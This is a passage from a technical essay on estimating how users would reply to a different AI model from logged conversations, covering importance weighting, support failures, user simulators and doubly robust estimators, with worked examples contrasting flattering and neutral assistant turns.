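The product of ratios describes the path a conversation took. If only its current state affects what happens next, the path doesn't matter. A state is a summary of everything so far that is relevant to the future, such as whether the user is currently annoyed. The weight can then compare how often the two assistants' conversations reach a state at turn t:

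d_t^ref(s) / d_t^log(s)

where d_t is the share of conversations in state s. Multiplying this by the ratio for the current assistant turn gives the weight for the user's next reply.

*Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) estimates the share of the reference assistant's conversations in each state, one step at a time. All conversations start from the same distribution of states. For each state, the method counts how often logged conversations moved from it to every other state, weighting each move by the ratio for that turn. Applying these weighted frequencies to the shares at one step gives the shares at the next. The method pools conversations that reached the same state by different paths, and each ratio covers only one turn.

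For example, let the state be whether the user agreed last time. Suppose users who agreed last time agree with a flattering turn with probability 0.9 and with a neutral one with probability 0.7. For users who didn't, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2. Late in a long conversation, 72% of the logging assistant's users agreed last time, compared with 44% of the reference assistant's. The state weights are 0.44/0.72 = 0.61 for users who agreed and 0.56/0.28 = 2 for those who didn't. Multiplying them by the ratio for the current turn gives weights with a mean square of 5.6. A million weighted conversations are then as informative as about 177,000 unweighted ones, at both the tenth reply and the hundredth, ignoring the error in the estimated shares.

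Xie and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of their estimate grows at most with the cube of the number of steps, instead of exponentially. They assume there are few enough states for each to recur often, the log records them, and the logging policy reaches every state the target policy reaches. The method may not help in short sequences. Liu and colleagues give a two-step example where the state weights have a variance of 0.32 and the full product has a variance of only 0.23, even with exact state shares.

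The larger obstacle for conversations is choosing the state. The full text of the conversation is the only summary certain to contain everything relevant, but just one sequence of turns leads to each text. The share of conversations that reach a particular text is therefore the probability of that whole sequence, and the ratio of the two shares is the original product of ratios. Pooling doesn't help either, because a history of several hundred words almost never occurs twice. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work by Jiang and Li showing that when the state is the entire history, no estimator can avoid exponential growth in general.

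State weights are only useful if the developer compresses the history, which brings back the risk of bias. In the example above, two users may both have agreed last time, one because she was convinced and the other to be polite. If they respond differently to the next turn, and the assistants produce these two kinds of agreement in different proportions, the estimate will be wrong because the state doesn't record why each user agreed.

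An embedding compresses a text into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses embeddings to evaluate single answers from a new model when only an old model's answers have human ratings. It weights the rated answers so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new answers in the embedding space, then uses the weighted ratings to correct a judge model's scores. The method needs no probabilities from the old or new model, but it assumes that the judge makes similar errors on answers with similar embeddings.

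A developer could use the same idea for branched replies, because she can have the reference assistant write a new turn for every recorded opening and compare embeddings. To use it for the average reply after several turns, she would need to know what the reference assistant's conversations look like by then, and those conversations include the user replies she is trying to estimate.

### ENIGMA, an early application to dialogue

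The most thorough attempt to use such weights for whole dialogues predates today's assistants. In *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) tried to predict how people would rate a chatbot, using rated conversations between people and other chatbots. Their method, ENIGMA, directly estimates how much more or less often each history and assistant turn would occur with the target chatbot than in the log. It therefore doesn't need the logging chatbots' probabilities, only what the target chatbot would write next at each point in the log.

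The estimate relies on a balance condition that applies to any function of a history and the assistant turn that follows it. If the weights are correct, the function's weighted average over the log stays the same when every conversation moves forward a step and the target chatbot writes the next turn. One part of the system searches for a function that violates this condition, while another adjusts the weights to remove the violation. Both use RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to encode the conversation. RoBERTa's internal representation compresses the histories, so the system can give similar weights to similar histories even though none occurs twice.

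The balance condition requires a process that never ends, but conversations end after different numbers of turns. Jiang and colleagues therefore pad each conversation with blank steps to a common length, T_max, and follow the last blank with the opening of another conversation. People rate each conversation once, at its end, so the average rating per step in this endless process is the chatbot's average rating divided by T_max. To get the final estimate, Jiang and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights, as in the self-normalised estimator. Without this division, the estimate didn't approach the true ratings.

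For their first test, they trained 24 chatbots to sell flight tickets, using different amounts of data from 402,038 dialogues between people. Twenty volunteers then talked to each chatbot five times, which gave 100 scored conversations per chatbot. For a second test, they used existing conversations with 29 chit-chat bots that people had rated on ten qualities. (The paper gives the number of conversations as 3,316 in one place and 2,616 in another.) In both tests, ENIGMA estimated each chatbot's ratings from conversations with the others. The table shows the average correlation with the ratings people actually gave, and compares ENIGMA with an evaluation that simulated conversations:

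| Test | ENIGMA | Simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tickets, all chatbots | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Flight tickets, only the better chatbots | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Chit-chat, all data | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Chit-chat, without conversations from similar chatbots | 0.65 | 0.36 |

With only a tenth of the chit-chat data, ENIGMA's correlation was 0.73.

These correlations are impressive, but the last row matters most for a developer whose reference assistant differs from the logging assistant. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that no such method works when the ratio between target and log is too large. They collected their log from chatbots similar to the ones under evaluation rather than using the dialogues between people, because human sellers almost always booked the right ticket and the chatbots often failed.

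The comparison with simulation is also out of date. For flight tickets, the simulated customer was a model the researchers had trained, and for chit-chat, each bot talked to a copy of itself. The researchers thought the algorithms of the time were far from able to imitate human users realistically. The results are therefore no evidence that weighting beats a current user model. Predicted ratings can also correlate highly with real ones and still be too high or too low, and the researchers predicted ratings of whole conversations, not the replies users would write.

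### Small changes to the assistant

A developer may only want to know the effect of a small change, such as whether flattering slightly less would lower agreement. *Estimating Dynamic Marginal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness* (Lai and Wager, 2026) shows that the effect of a very small change can be estimated from full histories without the variance growing exponentially.

Suppose the logging assistant hands over each turn to the reference assistant with a small probability ε. The ratio for a turn is then 1 + ε(r_t − 1), where r_t is the ordinary ratio π_ref/π_log. Multiplying these over T turns gives

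1 + ε · Σ_t (r_t − 1) + terms with ε² and higher powers

For very small ε, only the sum matters. The rate at which an outcome f at the end of the conversation changes with ε is therefore

E_log[ Σ_t (r_t − 1) · f ]

After ten turns in the running example, the mean square is 30.6 for the sum and 1.2 million for the full product. When there is an outcome at every turn, Lai and Wager multiply each (r_t − 1) by the total of the outcomes from that turn onward. Their result also applies to other small changes, such as raising all prices slightly. It requires sequential ignorability and a log that covers whatever the changed policy might do, but not a compressed state.

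The tests used simulated sequences of up to ten steps, in which a hidden condition affected the outcomes and the actions were single numbers, not text. They compared the weighted estimate with a fitted model of the outcomes and with a doubly robust combination of the two. With ten steps, the combination's 95% intervals contained the true effect in 93% to 96% of runs, compared with at most 54% for the fitted model alone. The typical error of the weighted estimate was 1.5 to 2.7 times that of the combination.

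The result for a small change does not scale linearly to a complete switch. In the version of the running example where flattery has an after-effect, the agreement rate at the second reply is 0.672 with the logging assistant, and its initial rate of change is −0.126 with respect to ε, the share of turns handed to the reference assistant. Handing over a tenth of the turns should therefore lower agreement to 0.659, and the exact figure is 0.658. For a complete switch (ε = 1), the same linear estimate gives 0.546, but the actual rate is 0.448, so the estimate misses almost half of the drop.

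For real text, replacing the product with a sum solves only part of the problem. If a single turn has a divergence of 10 nats, the mean square of r_t alone is at least 22,000, so even one term of the sum is extremely noisy. A developer could treat each token, instead of each turn, as a separate step. The terms would then be much smaller, but the estimate would describe an assistant that occasionally lets another model choose the next word. For a larger change, she could deploy a slightly altered assistant, collect a new log from it, and repeat the process, but users would have to talk to every version along the way.

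## Assistant turns that the log never contains

Estimates for a reference assistant are imprecise if it often writes a kind of turn that the logging assistant rarely writes, but a larger log improves them. A larger log doesn't help if the logging assistant never writes that kind of turn, because the log still contains no user replies to it.

Suppose the logging assistant in the running example gave neutral turns 1% of the time instead of 20%. A reply to a neutral turn would then have a weight of 0.9/0.01 = 90. The estimated agreement rate would approach the correct 0.43 as the log grew, with a standard error of about 0.044 at 10,000 logged replies and 0.0044 at a million.

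Now suppose the logging assistant always flatters. Every logged reply gets a weight of 0.1/1 = 0.1. Dividing the weighted agreements by the number of replies gives an agreement rate of 0.07, however large the log is. The same calculation for replies that don't agree gives 0.03, so the two shares add up to 0.10 instead of 1. The self-normalised estimator returns the logged rate of 0.70, which hides this shortfall. The effective sample size also looks perfect, because with equal weights it is the same as the actual number of replies.

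Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the bias of the weighted average equals what the missing actions would have contributed. In this example, that is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, the difference between 0.43 and 0.07. They define the support divergence as the probability that the target policy takes an action the logging policy never takes, which is 0.9 here. In a large log, the average weight is one minus the support divergence.

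### How support fails

In theory, a language model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every possible turn some probability. Truncated sampling gives some turns zero probability. If each token the reference assistant chooses has a 1% chance of being one that truncation rules out for the logging assistant, a 200-token turn avoids all such tokens with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. The logging assistant could not have written the other 87% of these turns word for word. Greedy decoding, described earlier, is the extreme case. But the logging assistant may still have been able to write turns with the same meaning in different words.

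A difference in substance is harder to correct for. An assistant instructed to agree with the user may never refuse a request, ask about the other side of a quarrel or say that the user is mistaken. Even if the probability of such a turn is one in a billion rather than zero, a log of a million turns will almost certainly contain no example.

Support can also fail for only some users, as with the earlier assistant that always flatters users who sound upset. Suppose 30% of users sound upset, and the rest get enough neutral turns to keep the overall share of neutral turns at 20%.

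*Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes a tension between ignorability and support. Adjusting for more information about each case makes it more plausible that nothing relevant is missing (ignorability), but it also makes the treatment easier to predict, until some cases could have received only one treatment (a lack of support). In a conversation, the developer has to adjust for the whole history, which grows with every turn.

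Their mathematical results show that this quickly becomes a problem. If equal numbers of conversations from both assistants are mixed, and the assistant in each conversation can't be identified with more than 90% certainty, the divergence between the two sets is at most 1.76 nats, whatever the conversations' length. Each turn in the running example adds 1.15 nats, so two turns exceed the limit. A conversation with two neutral turns has a 0.95 probability of coming from the reference assistant.

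Support can also disappear completely during a conversation. Suppose the logging assistant never gives two neutral turns in a row, but otherwise gives one a quarter of the time. In the long run, a fifth of its turns are neutral, as in the running example. The reference assistant gives neutral turns 90% of the time, so it soon leaves the part of the conversation space that the log covers:

| Assistant turns so far | Reference conversations that the logging assistant could also have had |
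|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 1.3% |

By the fifth turn, Nadia may have answered four plain questions and admitted that her sister never knew she was hurt. No user of the logging assistant has been in that situation, so the log has no evidence of how people reply in it.

### Bounds on the agreement rate

*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits the quantity of interest into a part the data determine and a part they don't. Suppose the logging assistant always flatters, and users agree after 70% of its turns. The reference assistant flatters in 10% of its turns, so those turns contribute 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 to its overall agreement rate. Its other turns are neutral, and the agreement rate after those could be anything from 0 to 1, so the total is between 0.07 and 0.07 + 0.9 = 0.97.

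A developer can narrow the range only by assuming something about the missing replies. If she assumes that flattery never lowers the agreement rate, then at most 70% of users would agree with a neutral turn, and the upper limit falls to 0.07 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.70. She then knows that the reference assistant's rate is no higher than the logged rate, but not whether it is lower.

The range is narrower if the log lacks neutral turns only for upset users. Replies are then missing for 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of the reference assistant's turns. If upset users otherwise reply like everyone else, the rest of the log contributes 0.322, so the range is 0.32 to 0.59.

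Khan and colleagues narrow such ranges further by assuming that the outcome changes gradually between similar cases. Suppose users are scored from 0 to 10 on how upset they sound, and the log has neutral turns only for scores up to 7. Users who score 7 agree with 40% of those turns. If each extra point can change the agreement rate by at most 5 percentage points, the rate is 35% to 45% for users who score 8, 30% to 50% for those who score 9, and 25% to 55% for those who score 10. If a tenth of all users have each of these three scores, the range for the reference assistant shrinks to 0.40 to 0.46. If each point can change the rate by up to 10 percentage points, the range is 0.38 to 0.48.

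Trying several limits shows how much the answer depends on the assumption, but we can't tell from the log which limit is right. People may respond quite differently to a plain question once they are very upset. The method also needs some neutral turns to start from, so it can't narrow the range of 0.07 to 0.97 when the logging assistant flatters everyone.

### A simulator always produces a reply

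Missing support at least shows up in a weighted estimate as an average weight that is too low. A user simulator has no comparable sign, because it writes a plausible reply to a neutral turn whether its training data contained thousands of such turns or none.

When the log contains only flattering turns, the likelihood doesn't depend on how the simulator responds to neutral turns. A simulator that agrees with 10% of neutral turns and another that agrees with 90% can fit such a log equally well. Their estimates of the agreement rate under the reference assistant would be 0.16 and 0.88. Running either simulator 100,000 times gives a standard error below 0.002, which measures only the randomness of the simulation.

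The simulator's behaviour after neutral turns then depends on its earlier training and how it generalises. That training has some value, since it includes many exchanges in which someone asks a friend an awkward question. But we can't confirm from the log that Nadia would answer an assistant the same way, and simulators in the ConvApparel tests did not always generalise well to unfamiliar assistants.

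One remedy that Sachdeva and colleagues examine is to use predictions only for the missing actions and real outcomes for everything else. In the example with upset users, a simulator whose agreement rate after the missing turns is 0.2 too high would raise the estimate by only 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.054. Another remedy is to forbid actions that the logging policy never takes. This removes the bias, but the estimate then describes a different assistant. A reference assistant that had to flatter every upset user would have an agreement rate of 0.51 instead of 0.43. A developer choosing among several candidate assistants can instead exclude those with a large support divergence. Sachdeva and colleagues found this particularly effective in their experiments on learning a policy.

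### Weighting by type instead of exact words

The main fix is to describe each turn by its type or meaning, as the running example does. It is then enough that the logging assistant could have written a turn of the same type as the reference assistant's, even if it could never have used the same words.

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, work out when this is valid. They have in mind systems such as recommenders, which choose among thousands of items. Each action has a description e, for example a film's genre. If x is the situation, the weight is

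p(e | x, π_ref) / p(e | x, π_log)

where p(e | x, π) is the probability that policy π takes an action with description e. The resulting estimate is right on average under two conditions. Every description that can occur under the target policy must also be possible under the logging policy, and the action may affect the outcome only through its description.

In their toy example, the target policy chooses one item 20% of the time, but the logging policy never chooses it, so ordinary weights can't account for that item. Every category of item occurs under both policies. The largest weight for an item is 4, while the largest weight for a category is only 1.5.

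For conversations, the second condition is the earlier requirement for merging turns into categories, that users react only to the type. Suppose that neutral turns can be statements or questions, and that users agree with 45% of the statements and 25% of the questions. The logging assistant makes neutral statements in 15% of its turns and asks questions in 5%. For the reference assistant, the figures are 30% and 60%. Overall, 40% of the logged neutral turns still meet with agreement, so a log with only two labels looks exactly like the original running example:

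| Turn | Logged replies | Agree | Weight by type | Weighted agreements | Separate weights | Weighted agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 800 | 560 | 0.125 | 70 | 0.125 | 70 |
| Neutral statement | 150 | 67.5 | 4.5 | 303.75 | 2 | 135 |
| Question | 50 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 56.25 | 12 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 640 | | 430 | | 355 |

Weighting by type gives 0.43, but the correct rate is 0.355. Saito and Joachims prove a general formula for this bias. For two forms a and b of the same type, it is

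p_log(type) · p_log(a | type) · p_log(b | type) · (q_a − q_b) · (w_b − w_a)

where q is the agreement rate for each form and w is its separate weight. Here this is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.075. The bias is zero if users react to both forms alike, or if the two assistants use the forms in the same proportions. If the logging assistant never asked questions and all its neutral turns were statements, the estimate would be 0.475, too high by 0.12, and nothing in the log would reveal the error.

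Finer types reduce this bias but make the weights more unequal. In the example, a million replies have an effective sample size of 246,154 when the developer weights by type and 128,000 when she separates statements from questions. Saito and Joachims found in simulations that leaving out part of the description can reduce the total error even though it adds bias. With 20 features that all affected the outcome, their estimator had the smallest error when it ignored four of them.

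They also simulated logging policies that left out up to 900 of 1,000 actions. With exact weights for the descriptions, their estimator's error hardly changed. With estimated weights, the error grew as more actions were missing, but it was still mostly lower than that of the alternatives. On real clicks from an online fashion shop with 240 items, the estimator beat ordinary weights in about 80% of resampled logs, but only after an automatic procedure had chosen which features to use. With all the features, it did about as well as ordinary weights. A shop already has categories for its items, but a developer has to invent types for assistant turns and have a model or a person assign them.

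*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) compares sentences by meaning instead of sorting them into fixed types. It weights each logged sentence by comparing how likely the two policies are to produce something near it. Nearness can decrease gradually with the distance between embeddings or end at a threshold. Like a coarse type, a wide neighbourhood can treat "Did your sister know you were hurt?" and "Did your sister hurt you?" as the same turn. If the logging assistant always flatters, the log may contain no neutral sentence near the ones the developer needs.

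### The effect of one property of a text

A developer who wants to know how much flattery itself affects a user's reply has to account for the assistant turn's topic, length and advice, which may also affect the reply. Holding the turn's whole text fixed would control for these, but it would also leave no variation in flattery, because the text determines whether a turn is flattering.

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, argue that this failure of support is often only apparent. They adjust for only some of the information in each text. They train a language model to predict two numbers for each text, the outcome if it has the property and the outcome if it doesn't. Texts with the same pair of predictions can then be compared even if their words differ, and these texts may include both polite and rude ones. The method estimates how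 likely a text with a given pair of predictions is to have the property, then uses this probability and the outcomes of real texts to correct the predictions.

They tested it on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products, simulating the outcomes so that they knew the true effect of a positive review. Across eight settings, the average error ranged from 0.002 to 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 when they used the predictions alone. The 95% intervals contained the true effect in only 57% to 87% of runs, but intervals based on the predictions alone almost never contained it.

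Among real complaints to a US consumer finance regulator, polite ones were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a response within 15 days. After the adjustment, politeness appeared to raise the chance by 20 points. The true effect is unknown, but the reversal shows how misleading a raw comparison of flattering and neutral turns might be.

The method estimates the effect of changing one property while holding related parts of the text fixed, so, like a minimal edit, it doesn't account for other ways the reference assistant may differ. It also can't make up for a lack of support in the log. If the log has no neutral turns, there are no outcomes from which to learn the second prediction.

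### Human choices with unfamiliar persuaders

*Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether a model of people's choices carries over to new conversation partners. In its mobile game, a bot plays a travel agent and sends the player one review of a hotel. The player decides whether to book, then learns whether the hotel was good. Each game has ten rounds, so players can work out how the bot behaves. One bot always sends the best review. Another sends the best review if the hotel is good and the worst if it isn't. A third sends the best review if the player booked in the previous round and a middling one otherwise.

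The researchers trained their predictors on 210 players who had faced six bots, and tested them on 35 other players who had faced six different bots. Together the players made 87,204 decisions. The main predictor got 82.6% of the test decisions right. The researchers then added simulated players to the training data. These players followed simple rules, such as trusting a bot whose reviews had recently proved accurate, and became increasingly likely to make the right choice. They played against bots whose strategies were drawn at random from 1,179 possibilities. Accuracy rose to 83.6% overall, and from 53.7% to 60.8% on the hardest 15% of decisions. When the training data contained only simulated players, overall accuracy was 78.6%.

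To measure how much accuracy falls when the bots change, Shapira and colleagues trained predictors on 34 players at a time. Accuracy on the test decisions was 81.8% when those players had faced the same bots as in the test and 80.2% when they had faced different ones. Some of this small drop may come from differences between the players, because the two groups downloaded the game in different months.

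These results are encouraging for predicting replies in histories that the log doesn't contain, but they are less informative about new kinds of turn, because all the bots chose from reviews of the same 1,068 hotels. A simple rule based only on how often earlier players had booked after the same review was right 77.4% of the time. A reference assistant that asks questions where the logging assistant flattered is more like a bot with its own reviews. The researchers also scored single choices between two options, and a predictor can do well at that while getting the overall booking rate wrong.

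### Checks before trusting an estimate

The turns in the log can't reveal which turns are missing from it, so a developer needs fresh turns from the reference assistant. Several checks are possible before she uses either method:

1. Have the reference assistant write turns for a sample of recorded histories, and calculate their probability under the logging assistant's actual sampling settings. The share with zero probability is the support divergence for exact words.
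2. Have both assistants write turns for the same histories, sort the turns by type, and compare the frequencies separately for each kind of user and each point in the conversation. If 1,000 draws from the logging assistant include no neutral turn, its probability of writing one could still be as high as about 0.3%.
3. Look at the average weight before normalising. In the example with upset users it is 0.73 overall, but 0.1 among the upset users themselves. In long conversations, a low average can also mean that a few very large weights happen not to have appeared.
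4. Train a classifier to predict from the history which type of turn the logging assistant will write next. By the results of D'Amour and colleagues, an accuracy of 97% with two types means that at most 30% of histories leave both types a probability of 10% or more. Dropping the other histories would discard most of the log and change which users the estimate describes.
5. Compare replies to different forms of the same type. If users agree with 45% of neutral statements and 25% of questions, the type is too coarse.
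6. Run the reference assistant with a user simulator for five turns and search the log for similar conversations. The simulated users may be unrealistic, but if nothing in the log comes close, the estimate for the fifth reply is an extrapolation.

If some turns are missing from the log, an analyst can calculate how far the estimate would move if every user agreed with those turns, or if none did, and report that range next to the estimate.

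## Combining the two methods and testing the result

A simulation has little noise but may be wrong by an unknown amount. Weighting is right on average if the assistants' probabilities are right, but it can be very noisy. The doubly robust estimator starts from the simulated answer and corrects it with weighted real replies.

### Correcting a simulated reply

Let x be the user's message and f whatever the developer measures on the reply, for example 1 if the user agrees and 0 if she doesn't. The user model's prediction of f after assistant turn a is q̂(x, a), and v̂(x) is the average of these predictions over the turns the reference assistant might write. For n logged replies, the estimate is

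(1/n) Σ_i [ v̂(x_i) + w_i · (f_i − q̂(x_i, a_i)) ]

The term v̂ is the simulated answer. The difference f − q̂ is the user model's error on a turn that a real user read, and the importance weight w makes each kind of turn count in proportion to how often the reference assistant would write it. With real text, the developer approximates v̂ by sampling several turns from the reference assistant and simulating replies to them, and approximates q̂ by simulating several replies to the logged turn.

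The over-agreeable simulator from earlier agrees with 0.8 of flattering turns and 0.6 of neutral ones, so its estimate for the reference assistant is 0.62. For a thousand logged replies, the correction is:

| Assistant turn | Logged replies | Predicted to agree | Agree | Difference | Weight | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 800 | 640 | 560 | −80 | 0.125 | −10 |
| Neutral | 200 | 120 | 80 | −40 | 4.5 | −180 |
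| Total | 1,000 | 760 | 640 | −120 | | −190 |

Dividing −190 by 1,000 gives a correction of −0.19, which lowers the estimate from 0.62 to 0.43, the correct rate. Without weights, the correction would be −0.12, the error with the logging assistant, and the estimate would be 0.50.

The estimator is right on average if either the user model or the weights are right. If the user model's predictions are right, the differences f − q̂ average zero after every kind of turn, so the correction does too, whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the weighted average of q̂ over the logged turns equals v̂, so the predictions cancel and leave the ordinary weighted average of real replies.

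Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, worked out what happens when both are wrong. Let Δ be the user model's error after a given turn, and let δ be 1 − π_log/π̂_log, where π̂_log is the developer's estimate of the logging assistant's probability. The bias is the average of Δ · δ over the reference assistant's turns. Suppose a classifier puts the probability of a neutral turn at 0.25 instead of 0.20:

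| Estimate | Correct weights | Weights from the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Over-agreeable simulator alone | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both combined | 0.43 | 0.465 |
| Weights combined with a correct user model | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Multiplying the errors gives a smaller error only if δ is close to zero. If the classifier put the probability of a neutral turn at 0.05, δ would be −3 for those turns and the combined estimate would be −0.11, which is much worse than the simulation alone and impossible because a rate can't be negative.

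If a developer saved the assistant's exact probabilities, her weights are already right. Her simulator then affects only the noise in the estimate, as long as she fits it to different conversations from those used for the correction. If the simulator had memorised the logged replies, it would predict each one perfectly, and the correction would be zero even if its predictions for the reference assistant were badly wrong. To avoid wasting data, Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, split the log into parts, correct each part with a model fitted to the others, and average the results. All of one user's conversations should go in the same part.

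### Several turns

Jiang and Li extend the estimator by applying the one-turn formula at every step, starting from the end. Suppose f is measured on the reply to the assistant's last turn, a_T. Let q̂_t be the simulated value of f if the conversation continues from h_t with the reference assistant, and v̂_t the same prediction just before the assistant writes turn t. With r_t for the ratio of the two assistants' probabilities for that turn, set D_{T+1} = f and calculate

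D_t = v̂_t + r_t · (D_{t+1} − q̂_t)

for t = T, T − 1, …, 1. The estimate is the average of D_1 over the log. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, write the estimator without recursion, which here becomes

D_1 = v̂_1 + Σ_t w_t · (v̂_{t+1} − q̂_t)

where w_t is the product of the ratios up to turn t, and v̂_{T+1} stands for f. Each difference in brackets is the change in the prediction once the real user's next reply is known. If the user model is right, these changes average zero.

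For a two-turn example, suppose first replies follow the running example, and second replies depend on both the assistant's latest turn and the user's first reply. Users who agreed the first time agree again with probability 0.9 after a flattering turn and 0.7 after a neutral one. For users who didn't agree the first time, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2. With the reference assistant, the agreement rate at the second reply is 0.435. The simulator has its usual errors at the first reply, and at the second it overestimates the probability of agreement after neutral turns by 0.1.

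Simulating both replies gives an estimate of 0.62. The simulator predicts agreement at the second reply with probability 0.81 for users who agreed the first time and 0.31 for those who didn't. Fewer real users than simulated ones agree the first time, so the first correction lowers the estimate by 0.095. The second correction, for the simulator's error at the second reply itself, lowers it by another 0.09, to 0.435.

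This is correct on average, but single conversations contribute wild values. Take a conversation with two neutral turns in which the user agrees and then disagrees. It has w_1 = 4.5 and w_2 = 20.25, so

D_1 = 0.62 + 4.5 × (0.81 − 0.61) + 20.25 × (0 − 0.80) = −14.68

Only averaging over many conversations brings this back to a sensible rate.

### Problems that remain

In the one-turn example with 10,000 logged replies, plain weighting has a standard error of 0.012. Adding the over-agreeable simulator reduces it to 0.0105, and adding a perfect user model reduces it to 0.0099, about what self-normalised weights achieve without any user model. The gain is small because most of the noise comes from whether each user happens to agree, which even a perfect model can't predict.

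Jiang and Li prove that this limits every unbiased estimator when the state is the whole history, as in a conversation, and the developer assumes nothing else about how users behave. The variance per conversation is at least

Σ_t E_log[ w_t² · Var(v_{t+1} | h_t) ]

where t runs from 0 to T, w_0 = 1, and v_{t+1} is the true expected outcome once the user's next reply is known. The squared weights remain even if the user model is perfect. For the fifth reply in the basic running example, a million conversations give a standard error of at least 0.016. Plain weighting gives 0.021, and self-normalised weights already come close to the limit without a user model. For the tenth reply, the limit is 0.54.

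Jiang and Li also propose a less noisy variant that corrects the model's predictions of rewards but trusts its predictions of what happens next, which in a conversation is the user's reply. This variant could help a developer who trusts her simulator's replies but not its predicted star ratings. It doesn't help if the replies are in doubt.

The correction can't fix the simulator's errors after types of turns that are missing from the log. If the logging assistant always flatters, every weight is 0.1, the correction is 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.01, and the estimate is 0.61. Self-normalised weights would give a correction of −0.10 and an estimate of 0.52, but this applies the simulator's error after flattering turns to neutral turns as well.

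Combining the methods also doesn't help if the log omits something that influenced both the assistant and the user. In the earlier example with a hidden memory, users in the log agree with 0.725 of flattering turns and 0.3 of neutral ones. For the reference assistant, a simulator fitted to that log, weights calculated from the transcripts, and the combination of the two all give an agreement rate of 0.3425. The correct rate is 0.43, so getting the same estimate from both methods is not evidence that either is correct.

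### Weighting the first turns and simulating the rest

A developer can reduce the noise by applying only the first few corrections. She weights real conversations up to some turn, then lets the reference assistant and the simulator continue them from there. The weights on the opening turns make this an estimate of the average reply rather than the branched reply.

In the two-turn example, correcting only for the first reply gives 0.62 − 0.095 = 0.525. This is 0.09 too high, but it uses only w_1. The table shows the typical (root mean squared) error, ignoring noise from the simulation itself:

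| Logged conversations | Simulate both replies | Correct the first, simulate the second | Correct both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The mixture is best in the smallest log, but correcting both replies is better in logs of a thousand conversations or more. When conversations have more turns, it takes a larger log to make another correction worthwhile, because each correction adds another ratio.

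Thomas and Brunskill's method, MAGIC, chooses the mixture automatically. It averages estimates that switch to the model at different steps, setting each one's share to minimise the estimated mean squared error. It judges each estimate's bias by how far it lies outside a confidence interval around the fully corrected estimate. If the log happens to lack the conversations with the largest weights, this interval can be far too narrow.

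In simulated tests, MAGIC usually came close to the better of the model and the weighted estimate. It beat both in a task where hidden information made the model wrong only in the early steps. User simulators are probably more accurate in the early turns than the late ones, because their errors build up. Weighting the first turns still helps, because the simulation then starts from real replies, but it doesn't correct the simulator's later errors.

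### A health coach with seven users

Ozolcer and Bae applied the doubly robust estimator to their log from the health coach, with the same two choices per turn (tool and style) and the same cap of 50 on the weights. The log has 350 turns, of which 280 have star ratings. For satisfaction, they predicted each rating with a fitted model and used the weighted real ratings to correct the predictions. For the objective score, which covered whether tools worked and some engagement signals, they used only self-normalised weights.

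They compared four rules for using tools such as web search. Always using a tool got the highest combined score, 0.304, while never using one got 0.044. But always using a tool did worse than never using one on both the objective score (0.229 against 0.328) and satisfaction (−0.654 against −0.623). This may be because the combined score gives tool results more weight for people with high health literacy, who seemed to benefit from tools. A developer choosing a rule would have to decide whether she wants that weighting.

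The satisfaction estimates for all four rules were between −0.62 and −0.66 standard deviations. If zero is the average rated turn, as is usual on such a scale, the estimates imply that every rule would please users less than the coach they had. That is hard to believe of the rule that never uses a tool, because logged turns without a tool averaged 4.38 stars and those with one averaged 4.02. An error that affects all four estimates seems more likely.

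The study's main conclusion is that always using a tool harms some users. Compared with never using one, it lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.44 for people with low health literacy and high self-confidence, and raised it by 0.53 for people with high literacy and low self-confidence. But the study had only seven people in four groups, fewer than two per group on average, so these may be differences between individuals. The reported intervals come from resampling the 23 sessions, which treats sessions with the same person as independent.

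These estimates are again for single turns, not whole conversations. Ozolcer and Bae didn't run the alternative rules with users, so nobody knows how accurate the estimates are.

### Language-model agents in simulated environments

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* compares its estimates with real runs of the agents it evaluates. The agents act in four text environments: a question-answering task with search, a science game, a household game and a mock online shop. There are no human users, so the environment's next message takes the place of the user's reply.

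The paper's system, ADWM, is a simulator trained on another agent's logged runs. It compresses each message into a list of numbers. It then generates the next list all at once, starting from random noise, instead of writing token by token. The agent under evaluation reads the result and acts.

ADWM also steers each message towards ones that would make the agent's later actions probable. The paper justifies this with a formula that multiplies the probability of a logged run by the new agent's probabilities, and it claims the result can match the new agent's runs exactly. But the formula doesn't divide by the logging agent's probabilities. In the running example, it would make 31% of the reference assistant's turns flattering instead of 10%. In a conversation, this steering would make simulated users more likely to say things that the assistant answers predictably, although real users don't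 know what it will say next.

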